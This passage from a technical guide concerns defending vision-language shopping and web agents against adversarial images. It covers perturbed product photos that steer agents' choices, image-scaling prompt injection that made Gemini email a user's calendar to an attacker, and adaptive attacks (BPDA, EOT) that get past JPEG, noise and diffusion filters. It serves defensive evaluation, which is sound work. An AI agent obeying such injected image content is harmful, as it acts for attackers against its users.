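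The 83.7% success rate is an average over four open-weight models, and results ranged from 64% to 99% depending on the model and the format of its instructions. Attacks that directly targeted the model's written reasoning, with the same budget, succeeded 61% of the time. A short instruction written on the photo worked 36% of the time, though Seip and Hein used one fixed sentence and didn't refine it. On a mock booking site with eight listings, where the attacker's picture took up less of the screen, the perturbation succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for unaltered pictures.

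Other perturbation attacks have more harmful goals. Seip and Hein cite Aichberger and colleagues (2025), who placed malicious image patches at fixed positions on otherwise harmless websites to make an agent output a malicious link. A seller in our shop usually can't choose where an image appears, so this attack better suits someone who controls a fixed part of the page.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, studied how the model's answer becomes an action in the browser. Many web agents give each clickable item a label, and a program extracts the chosen label from the model's answer and ignores the rest. They therefore targeted only the label, which reduced the number of target tokens by 87%. They also varied the neighbouring items and the position of the attacker's picture while computing the perturbation.

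With a budget of 16/255, the agents clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of 2,250 tasks on average. Han and colleagues used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack, so every success meant that the agent had changed its choice. One of the agents also continued to the final purchase or booking in 87% of tasks. Success was lower on sites for home services, at 69% to 80%, partly because their pictures are often smaller. Han and colleagues tested the attack on the same page layouts they had used to compute the perturbations, so these figures are best read as a measure of what a well-informed attacker can do. Most of the models are also a few years old.

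### When a perturbation carries over to another model

An attacker who can't get the agent's model can compute a perturbation on a different one and hope that it transfers. This seems to work better when the two models are more alike. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer a different simple question from the one the user had asked, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. With the best source model for each target, the attack succeeded in 66% of cases on average. Most of the targets were older models with similar designs, and some success rates were above 90%. Perturbations computed on Qwen2-VL succeeded against its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, in only 13% to 29% of cases.

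Seip and Hein tested whether photos altered to attack a model also work on fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training an existing model further. On three of the four fine-tuned models, the success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. On the fourth, it fell from 94% to 58% with one style of instructions and from 81% to 35% with another. A company therefore can't count on its own fine-tuning to protect it, even if it keeps the new weights secret. The seller also doesn't need to know which open model the agent uses. A single photo computed for three models at once had a success rate 5 to 24 percentage points lower than photos made for each one. But on two closed models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the altered photos did little better than ordinary ones.

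Chen and colleagues suggest that one reason perturbations fail on closed models is that the attacker's target is so specific. To fool a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, an attacker has to hit one class out of 1,000. A tool call of 20 tokens is one string out of about 10¹⁰⁸, and small differences between models can make the attack miss it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Seip and Hein's agents had only five products to choose from, and their photos still failed on the closed models. Differences in how the models process images probably matter as well.

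Closed models may still be vulnerable to perturbations despite these failures. Carlini and colleagues showed that weak text attacks could make a model look more robust than it was, and today's transfer attacks may do the same. An agent built on a closed model may also contain an open-weight part, such as a smaller model that captions images. Researchers have attacked agents by perturbing an image so that its caption contains the attacker's instruction.

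### Matching the filter to the attack

A developer building an agent on an open-weight model should plan for both written words and pixel perturbations. On a closed model, written words are the more urgent problem, and a filter that only disturbs fine pixel values addresses the attack that currently works least. Such a filter may fail even against perturbations. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression weakened their attack, but the attack regained much of its strength when they accounted for JPEG in advance.

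| Attack | What the attacker needs | Visibility to people | Filters aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed on the agent's model | The model's weights, or those of the open model it came from | Hard to notice at 8/255 | Re-encoding, purification, randomized smoothing |
| Perturbation computed on other models | The weights of similar models | From hard to notice to obvious, depending on the budget | Re-encoding, purification, randomized smoothing |
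| Plain written words | No weights; access to the model for testing helps a great deal | Visible to anyone who looks | Removal of written text |
| Faint written words | The same, and a model that reads low-contrast text | Easy to miss | Removal of written text, with a detector that reads faint text |
| Words that appear when the image shrinks | An image generator and a model to test on; heavy shrinking before the agent's model reads the image | Blended into a textured scene | Removal of written text, at the size the model receives |

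## Testing a filter: clean cost and attackers who know the filter

After choosing which attacks to stop, a developer has to test whether a filter stops them and how much it harms performance on harmless inputs. Lin and colleagues' tests on the shop page are a good model. They measured accuracy on harmless pages, then tested the filters against an unaware attacker, who knows the agent's model but not the filter, and an adaptive attacker, who knows both. They also compared each elaborate filter with simple ones that reduced accuracy on harmless pages no more than it did.

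### Measuring clean cost

Clean cost is the accuracy an agent loses on harmless inputs because of the filter. If the agent picks the right product on 93% of clean pages without a filter and on 90% with one, the clean cost is 3 percentage points.

The test has to use the agent's own inputs at the size the agent uses. Many purifiers first shrink every image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their generative model works at. Shrinking the shop page this way would reduce each 176 × 176 photo on it to about 47 × 83. On TextVQA, a set of questions about photographs that contain text, one purifier lowered the score by 35.7 points with this shrinking and by 4.0 points when it processed the full-size image in tiles.

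The test also has to run the filter the way the agent will. A purifier adds random noise, so its output varies from run to run. The 4.0-point loss was measured by running the purifier 20 times and keeping the most common answer. Single runs of the same purifier lost 10.8 points on average, and a developer who can't run it 20 times per screenshot should quote that figure.

For filters that block inputs, the harm is false alarms. The harmless test pages should include some that resemble attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on their own malicious pop-up pages, and it stopped every attack. But on harmless pop-ups of the same kind, its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for agents that also read the page's code, and to 38.9% for agents that only see screenshots.

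### Attacking without knowledge of the filter

An unaware attacker computes a perturbation on the agent's model as if there were no filter. Lin and colleagues used two main types of perturbation on 60 pages. Without a filter, one made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 pages and the other on 37, and at least one worked on 43. They therefore scored each page by its most damaging attack. Averaging over attacks would make a filter look better than it is, because a real attacker can try several.

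Even an attacker who is unaware of the filter knows that shops shrink and compress photos. Lin and colleagues prepared the second type of perturbation to survive this by computing it under random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. They then halved each photo's width and height, saved it as a JPEG and enlarged it again. After this, the unprepared type worked on only 2 pages, down from 41, but the prepared type still worked on 31. Testing a filter only on unprepared perturbations could therefore make it seem to stop attacks that the shop's own compression already stops.

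### Attacking through the filter

An adaptive attacker designs the attack to pass the filter. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise developers not to rely on keeping the filter secret to prevent this. They accept small secrets that are easy to replace and that an attacker can't work out by querying the system, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A fixed JPEG quality setting is a poor secret because there are only about 100 possible settings, and an attacker can prepare for many at once.

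Attackers usually follow the gradient, but many filters leave no gradient to follow. Suppose a filter reduces the number of colours by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 104, 105 and 106 all become 96. Because a tiny change to the photo doesn't change the filter's output, the gradient is zero. An attacker can still get past the filter with a larger change. Raising a value of 105 by 8, to 113, raises the output from 96 to 128, an increase of 32.

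Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so one step with a slope of zero wipes out the whole gradient. The attacker runs the real filter g on the way forward, but on the way back replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A filter is supposed to leave a picture looking much the same, so the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing, with a slope of 1:

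slope of L(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of L at g(x).

As before, L measures how far the attack is from working. The estimate is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors are small enough that it still makes progress.

Random filters need a second tool, expectation over transformation (EOT). If a filter shifts or resizes the photo at random, a gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker instead lowers the average of L over the filter's random choices. The slope of an average equals the average of the slopes, so the attacker can draw n random versions of the filter, compute the gradient through each, and use

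(1/n) × (slope₁ + slope₂ + … + slopeₙ).

This often takes only a few draws. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 per step were enough against a network that randomly switches off some of its own units. Lin and colleagues used two. Switching to eight late in the attack changed the results for two purifiers by at most 2.5 points.

Athalye and colleagues applied these tools to image-classifier defences that ICLR, a leading conference, accepted in 2018. Seven of the nine they studied relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or numerically unusable. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table shows four of these defences.

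| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five image transformations, a set that included JPEG and fewer colour levels | Rounding and random choices | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | Hard thresholds | 50% | 0% |
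| PixelDefend, an early purifier | A long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |

The resizing defence chooses at random from about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers had called it computationally impossible to attack many more of these at once, but an attack that works on a moderate sample usually works on the rest. The original tests were misleading because accuracy stays high both when a filter is robust and when the search fails to find the photos that would fool the model.

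A test can use both tools and still be poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with some adaptive attack. A common mistake in those earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those used in the earlier tests.

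One of their recommendations is to attack the whole filter and use its true gradient wherever there is one. *SmoothShift* (2026), which tests a filter for vision-language models, does this and approximates only one step, a hard selection between values. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) approximates the gradient of an entire purifier by treating it as a step that changes nothing, because computing the true gradient takes a lot of computation. It also leaves one rival filter out of the adaptive test for the same reason, so that filter's robustness to an adaptive attacker is unknown. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten times as long doesn't make a defence more robust.

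Adaptive attacks that use written words don't need gradients. Zhang and colleagues had a small open model rewrite pop-ups and change their backgrounds, using the defence's responses to up to ten attempts per page. SnapGuard, one of the defences they tested, checks a screenshot's visual complexity and looks for suspicious phrases. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, it had reduced the attack success rate from 89.3% to 15.9% for agents that also read the page's code. The adaptive attacker raised the rate to 80.6%. Most of the earlier alarms had come from plain borders around the screenshots, which made the pages look suspiciously simple, so little of the earlier reduction came from recognising attacks.

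Adaptive attacks can now be automated to some extent, which Tramèr and colleagues had held was impossible. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can break image defences on their own.

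### Checking that the attack was strong enough

Every adaptive test gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. Two checks can reveal a weak attack.

The first is to continue the attack until it stops improving. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether more attacks succeed. Lin and colleagues raised the number of steps from 60 to 180 on 20 pages and added a fresh start with a different method. The agent's accuracy behind one purifier fell by another 15 points (95% interval 2.5 to 30), so the 60-step attack had overstated that purifier's protection. For a second purifier, the drop was only 2.5 points.

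The second check is to raise the perturbation budget and confirm that accuracy falls. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a sound attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. At half the full range, an attacker can turn any picture into plain grey, so if a classifier still does better than chance, the attack is faulty. On the shop page, the seller controls only one of five photos, so accuracy need not fall to chance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also warns that when a test uses a single budget, a failed attack can be mistaken for real robustness.

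Lin and colleagues ran this check on just 10 pages. For both purifiers, accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% at budgets from 8/255 to 24/255, then fell to 30% and 35% at 128/255. The drop at 128/255 is reassuring, but the steady accuracy at smaller budgets could mean either that small perturbations don't survive purification or that the attack got stuck, and 10 pages are too few to tell.

Another warning sign is a direct attack that does worse than one computed on a different model. One version of thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under direct attack, but perturbations computed on another model reduced it to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used those perturbations too, so the direct attack can't have been the strongest one available.

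### Comparing filters of equal clean cost

Most filters become more robust when they damage the input more. In the unaware test, the agent was correct on 40% of attacked pages with JPEG compression at quality 60, at a clean cost of 3.0 points. At quality 10, it was correct on 68.3%, at a clean cost of 7.5 points. A new filter with a clean cost of 7.5 points therefore has to beat 68.3% to be worth its extra complexity.

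Lin and colleagues tested many settings of JPEG compression, colour-level reduction and added noise. For each type, they chose the setting with the highest clean cost that did not exceed the new filter's, then compared the new filter with the best of the three. The matching is only approximate because they measured clean cost on just 200 pages. JPEG at quality 75 is gentler than at quality 60, yet its measured clean cost was higher, at 4.0 points, a difference of only two pages. Comparing against several neighbouring settings as well would be safer.

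### How much the numbers can vary

With JPEG at quality 60, the agent was correct on 24 of 60 pages, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6.3 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 28% to 52%. Lin and colleagues got almost the same interval by resampling the pages 10,000 times. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many pages. On 273 new pages with the same filter, the agent was correct on 44.0%, with an interval of 38.1% to 49.8%.

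A comparison of two filters on the same pages should use the confidence interval for the page-by-page difference between them. This interval is usually narrower than the filters' separate intervals suggest, because some pages are difficult for both.

A measured false-alarm rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. None of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested raised a false alarm in 60 runs on ordinary pages. But these were three runs on each of 20 pages, and repeated runs on the same page add little information. If the true rate were 5%, a detector would still raise no alarms on 20 independent pages 36% of the time.

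Small rates matter because agents take many steps. The following figures assume that every step or attempt is independent of the others:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The filter causes an error in 3% of steps | 0.97²⁰ | About 54% of 20-step tasks have no such error |
| The filter raises a false alarm in 1% of steps | 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ | About 39% of 50-step tasks are interrupted |
| An attack succeeds in 10% of attempts | 1 − 0.9²⁰ | At least one of 20 attempts succeeds about 88% of the time |

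Real errors tend to cluster. If a filter makes one shop's small print unreadable, the agent may fail there repeatedly and have no trouble elsewhere. In the extreme case where all the errors fall in the same tasks, 97% of the 20-step tasks would have none. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. An attacker's attempts aren't independent either, since a seller can learn from each failure and do better than 88%. The best way to measure these effects is to run whole tasks with the filter in place.

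### When a test with an unaware attacker is still useful

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know the defence, and call resisting them an "absolute bare-minimum". That is right for anyone claiming that a filter is robust. But a shop also has to estimate its losses over the next few months, and most of the attacks it faces may be copies that nobody has adapted to its filter.

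Some evidence suggests that real attacks are still crude. Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. According to SecurityWeek, Google found no particularly sophisticated attacks, though malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and consists mainly of static pages, so the scan is weak evidence about product photos. In network intrusion detection, a different field, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection.

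A result measured against attackers who don't know about the filter stays valid until someone finds it worthwhile to attack the filter, which takes only modest work. *AutoDojo* tested five text defences that had kept the success rates of fixed attacks very low, and a modest automated search raised attack success against four of them. Only one person has to do this work, because an adapted attack can work on other agents that use the same defences. When Zhang and colleagues reused their adapted pop-ups on two such agents without further changes, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on average.

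A filter that one small shop built for itself may go unstudied for a long time, while one that ships with a popular browser is an obvious target from its first day. In either case, results from testing against attackers who don't know about the filter no longer hold once a widely shared attack tool includes it. A developer can watch for this by rerunning that test whenever new attack tools come out. For decisions where a single successful attack would do serious harm, such as whether to let the agent make payments, the developer should use the results for attackers who know the filter and adapt to it.

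## Re-encoding: JPEG, resizing, fewer colours and added noise

Re-encoding is the easiest kind of filter to add, because common image software already offers JPEG compression, resizing and colour reduction, and the model needs no changes. Defenders hope it will remove the attacker's changes along with detail that people barely notice. Adding random noise has the same purpose, but it covers detail up rather than discarding it.

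### How JPEG treats a small change

CCITT's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images* (1992) defines the JPEG format. An encoder usually converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It often halves the width and height of the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values. The brightness channel of our seller's 176 × 176 photo has 22 × 22 = 484 blocks.

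The encoder rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns made from cosine waves. The first pattern is flat and carries the block's average brightness. The others range from broad gradients to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is called a coefficient, and the 64 coefficients hold the same information as the 64 original values. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which causes the main loss of information. The decoder multiplies the rounded numbers by the step size and adds up the patterns.

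Suppose the step size is 16 and a coefficient of the clean photo is 35:

| Attacker's change | Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2.19 | 2 | 32 |
| +4 | 39 | 2.44 | 2 | 32 |
| +6 | 41 | 2.56 | 3 | 48 |

JPEG's rounding removes the change of 4. The change of 6 crosses the rounding boundary at 40 and becomes a change of 16, almost three times as large.

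Lin and colleagues derived a rule from this. Rounding is certain to remove a change smaller than half the step size minus the distance between the clean coefficient and its restored value, which here is 8 − 3 = 5. They used the rule to predict how much of a perturbation JPEG would undo. The correlation between this prediction and the agent's accuracy was only 0.26 on shop pages and 0.19 on photographs containing text, so rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect.

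Whether JPEG shrinks or enlarges a perturbation overall depends on where the clean coefficients lie between rounding boundaries. If they are spread evenly, a change of 6 crosses a boundary in 6 out of 16 cases and becomes a change of 16 each time. The average change is still 6, but it is concentrated in fewer coefficients. In most photos, however, the fine patterns are weak, so their coefficients lie near zero, far from any boundary. JPEG also uses the largest steps for these patterns. At quality 50, common software uses steps of about 10 to 16 for the coarsest brightness patterns and about 100 for the finest, so a fine-pattern coefficient that starts at zero has to change by about 50 to avoid being rounded back to zero.

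*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded from experiments that JPEG and its successor JPEG2000 help against such attacks mainly by suppressing fine detail.

JPEG stops many perturbations that weren't designed to survive it, but an attacker who expects it can use coarse patterns that do survive. For example, changing all 64 brightness values in a block by 8 steps gives a change with an ℓ2 size of √(64 × 8²) = 64, and rewriting the block as cosine patterns preserves that size. If a change of this size is spread evenly across the 64 coefficients, each moves by 8, and JPEG rounds most of these changes away at common quality settings. If the attacker puts it all into the flat pattern, that one coefficient moves by 64, which survives even at quality 10.

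### What the other steps discard

Halving an image's width and height replaces each 2 × 2 group of pixels with roughly their average. If an attacker changes the four pixels by +8, −8, −8 and +8, the changes cancel, but if all four change by +8, the whole change remains. Enlarging the image afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail. Blurring also averages neighbouring pixels, but keeps the image the same size.

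Colour reduction rounds pixel values. With 3 bits per channel, each channel has 8 levels about 36 steps apart. Unlike JPEG, this rounding doesn't target fine patterns. If a photo's values are spread evenly, a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary 22% of the time and then shifts the rounded value by 36, so the average change is still 8. Lin and colleagues tested colour reduction against an attacker who didn't know about it, with a perturbation budget of 64/255, which is large enough to see. The agent was correct on 26.7% of attacked pages with 16 levels per channel and 36.7% with 8 levels. Going down to 4 levels increased the accuracy lost on clean pages from 3.0 to 10.0 points without improving accuracy on attacked pages.

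It is harder to explain why adding noise can help, because random changes barely moved the score in the weighted-sum example, so noise would hardly affect the seller's attack. Noise can help only because real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, and some perturbations depend on finely tuned responses that noise disrupts.

### Early hopes and adaptive attacks

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) was one of the first tests of JPEG as a filter. Its image classifier was normally right 58% of the time. A perturbation of 1/255 cut this to 23%, and JPEG at quality 75 brought it back to 48%. At 10/255, JPEG raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%. These results fit the arithmetic above, since changing every value by one step moves a typical coefficient by only about 1.

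Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help as much as JPEG. They took JPEG's changes to the pixels, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the attacked images. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, so JPEG's benefit must come from the particular changes it makes.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG, 3-bit colour, and cropping with rescaling, along with two more elaborate methods. One discards random pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest. The other, image quilting, replaces small patches of the picture with similar ones from a store of a million clean patches. A classifier with 76% accuracy on clean images correctly classified 40% to 60% of attacked images when its predictions were averaged over 30 random crops. Quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks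 if the classifier had been retrained on quilted images and the attacker had computed the perturbation on an ordinary classifier.

Even then, JPEG and colour reduction did poorly against an attacker who had the retrained classifier but didn't know about the filter. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong filter should be random and hard to differentiate.

Athalye and colleagues showed that neither property was enough. They used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against JPEG and fewer colours, and both against the two elaborate methods. These attacks defeated all five filters. *GraCIAS* (2020) later reported results for JPEG alone against BPDA with a budget of 16 steps. Three of four classifiers got every image wrong, and the fourth got 9.8% right.

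In all of these tests, the attacker could alter the whole image, but our seller can alter only one photo on the page, so a filter has a better chance of working.

### JPEG against the shopping attack

Seip and Hein tested several simple filters against their altered product photos. The table shows how often each of four open-weight models chose the seller's product when given the instruction format Seip and Hein had used to compute the perturbations. With five products on the page, a rate of about 20% means the attack has no effect.

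| Filter | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo, no filter | 19.5% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Attack, no filter | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75, attack prepared for it | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |
| Mild blur | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
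| Stronger blur | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| Noise, standard deviation 2 steps | 83.5% | 60.5% | 94.9% | 66.2% |
| Noise, standard deviation 4 steps | 50.7% | 31.6% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Noise, standard deviation 8 steps | 20.6% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Darkening by 15 steps | 89.3% | 78.0% | 97.5% | 73.4% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the seller's success rate with the original attack on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. Darkening the image barely helped, even though it changed most pixels by more than the attacker had. Darkening shifts pixels uniformly, so it preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, which the attack evidently depends on.

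Seip and Hein then computed new perturbations through a smooth approximation of JPEG and tested them behind real JPEG at the same quality. The success rate on Qwen3-VL rose to 53.3%, recovering a little under half of the drop JPEG had caused. On GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, the new perturbations recovered less than a fifth of the drop. At a budget of 8/255, JPEG still made this attack much harder, at least for an attacker using this method.

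Lin and colleagues found much less protection under harsher conditions. Their attacker could change the photo by up to 64/255 and knew the exact page on which it would appear. When the attacker also knew the filter, the agent's accuracy behind JPEG at quality 60 fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. With noise at a standard deviation of 16 steps, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. (Some diffusion purifiers did far better at a similar clean cost.)

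They also ran Seip and Hein's attack on their own pages. With the JPEG and blur settings from Seip and Hein's paper, the agent stayed correct on 95% to 97% of the pages. With the same settings, it stayed correct on only 28% to 32% when the perturbations were prepared for ordinary web compression and had the larger budget.

Lowering the JPEG quality below what the attacker expects helps only until the attacker prepares for a wider range. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG on photographs containing text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their first set of attacks included perturbations prepared for qualities from 60 to 95, and JPEG at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9%. When they added one perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy at quality 20 fell to 57.1%. At quality 50, close to the range the first set covered, the extra perturbation made almost no difference.

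### When shrinking creates the attack

Re-encoding can also turn a harmless-looking picture into an attack. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look innocent at full size but show written instructions when a service shrinks them for its model. In the security company's demonstration on Google's Gemini command-line tool, a user uploaded such an image, and the model followed the hidden text and emailed the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image, and the connection to the user's other apps approved every action automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another company's AI service. The report gives no success rates.

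The trick depends on how software shrinks images. The crudest method, nearest neighbour, keeps some pixels and ignores the rest, so shrinking a picture from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256 keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who sets those pixels determines the whole small picture, while the other 94% can show something else. If the software averaged all 16 pixels instead, changing one by the full 255 steps would move the result by only about 16. Bicubic interpolation, a smoother method, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others, and Trail of Bits could exploit that too.

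The attacker has to know which resizing method the service uses and how its software implements it, because libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits worked this out for each service by sending test patterns and studying what came back. Zhao and colleagues' images also reveal text when shrunk, but they rely on shapes that models miss at full size, so carefully averaging the pixels wouldn't remove those shapes.

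Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images at all and limiting the size of uploads instead. It advises against looking for the safest shrinking method, since attacks aren't limited to the methods it studied. If a service must transform an image, it should show the user what the model will actually see. In its view, the strongest protection is a safeguard outside the filter that requires the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. A preview doesn't help when an agent shops unattended, so the size limit and the confirmation matter more in that case.

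A developer who adds resizing as a filter may be adding the step this attack needs. Other transformations could be open to similar attacks. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a Black Hat Europe 2025 talk on the same work, names audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots and often accompanies colour reduction.

### Small print goes first

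Small print often has strokes only one or two pixels wide, and these filters discard detail that fine. Shrinking a page to half its width and height by averaging turns a black line one pixel wide on a white background into a grey line with half the contrast. Shrinking it to a quarter of its width and height leaves a quarter of the contrast. A heading with strokes 8 pixels wide would still have strokes about 2 pixels wide at that size, at close to full contrast.

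JPEG preserves black text better than grey text. A vertical line one pixel wide and 20 steps darker than its background produces no coefficient above about 28. At quality 10, JPEG rounds most of the relevant coefficients to zero unless they reach a threshold of between 25 and 130, so the line largely disappears. The same line in black on white produces coefficients of up to about 360 and remains visible, with some smudging around it. Thin coloured letters can degrade more, because JPEG often stores colour at half the width and height.

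Seip and Hein warn that strong filters may harm tasks that involve reading text or fine detail, but they couldn't measure this in their shop because it showed no prices and all five products were acceptable choices. Lin and colleagues' shop has a right answer, but it depends on a photo, so the performance drops they measured there on clean images are little evidence of whether the agent could still read a price. Shrinking images to 256 × 256 pixels increased one purifier's drop on clean images by 13.5 points on shop pages. On photographs containing text, it increased the drop by about 32 points with either of two models.

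Large written instructions remain readable after all of these changes, as does a price in letters of the same size and darkness. The effect on faint writing is less predictable. If each channel is reduced to 8 levels, letters with a value of 193 on a background of 185 disappear, because both values become 182. But letters with a value of 206 on a background of 198 become clearer, because the letters change to 219 and the background to 182, which increases the difference between them from 8 to 37.

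Chandwaney and Mukherjee's *Mitigating Visual Prompt Injection via Image Manipulation and Consensus Evaluation* proposes using this effect for detection. Their system gives a model the original screenshot along with copies in fewer colours or in black and white, and raises an alarm if its answers differ. They report no test results. A harmless page could also set off the alarm if its small grey print is readable in the original but missing from a copy.

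## Purification with diffusion models

A seller who expects JPEG compression can put a perturbation into coarse patterns that the compression keeps. Noise strong enough to mask those patterns would, on its own, also make the product hard to recognise. Purification can add that much noise because a generative model repairs the image afterwards.

### How a diffusion model cleans an image

Most current purifiers use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Developers train it by adding random noise to ordinary pictures and having it predict that noise. It can then generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting a little of the noise it predicts.

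Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a network to clean existing pictures. Their filter, DiffPure, first mixes the image x with noise:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε.

Here the pixel values run from −1 to 1, and ε holds one random number per value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise level t runs from 0, where α is 1 and the image is unchanged, to 1, where α is close to 0 and the image is almost entirely noise. DiffPure then runs the denoising steps from level t back to 0 and passes the result to the agent's model, which needs no retraining.

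With the noise schedule these networks commonly use, α(0.2) is about 0.66. The filter multiplies each pixel value by 0.81 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.58. Relative to the dimmed picture, this is equivalent to a standard deviation of 92 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The strongest plain noise that Lin and colleagues tested was 32 steps, and it lowered scores on clean shop pages by 6.5 points. Purification at t = 0.2 lowered them by only 4.0 points, because the network repaired most of the damage.

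### How much noise is enough

Nie and colleagues proved that as t grows, noisy attacked images become statistically more similar to noisy clean ones. They also proved a limit, which holds with high probability, on how far the purified image can end up from the clean one:

distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/α(t) − 1) + C₂ · ½ ln(1/α(t)).

‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C₂ depends on the denoising network. At t = 0 the filter does nothing, so only the ‖δ‖ term is left. The other two terms grow with t, because more noise destroys more of the picture. The filter therefore needs enough noise to hide the attack but not so much that it loses the content.

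Neither result establishes which t is enough. If the seller changes every value in the product photo by 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 9.6 on the scale from 0 to 1. The noise at t = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.36 on that scale. Someone who knew the exact pattern could still detect it in the noisy photo, at about 27 standard deviations above chance. Because the noise hasn't erased the perturbation, purification works only if the network doesn't rebuild it or the agent's model no longer responds to what remains.

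Measurements are consistent with this explanation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore a model's response to what it was on the clean image, and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation's effect. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. It concluded that purifiers are poor at removing perturbations and owe their robustness mostly to randomness, which hides the effective directions of attack. Randomness can't be the whole explanation on shop pages, since plain random noise did badly there, but the denoising network lets a filter use much more randomness.

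Too much noise causes what *NADD* (2026) calls purification error, in which denoising produces a picture of something else. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a small photo of a dog that a classifier recognised as a dog after purification at t = 0.06 but mistook for a frog at t = 0.1. They note that such purified versions can look the same to a person.

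### Fitting the noise to the image

No single noise level suits every image, so several later purifiers are designed to adjust where they add noise, or how much, based on each image.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add more noise where the model concentrates. They measure how strongly the model responds at each position, mark the positions above a threshold, and use the marked area as a mask M:

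noisy image = M · x(t_high) + (1 − M) · x(t_low).

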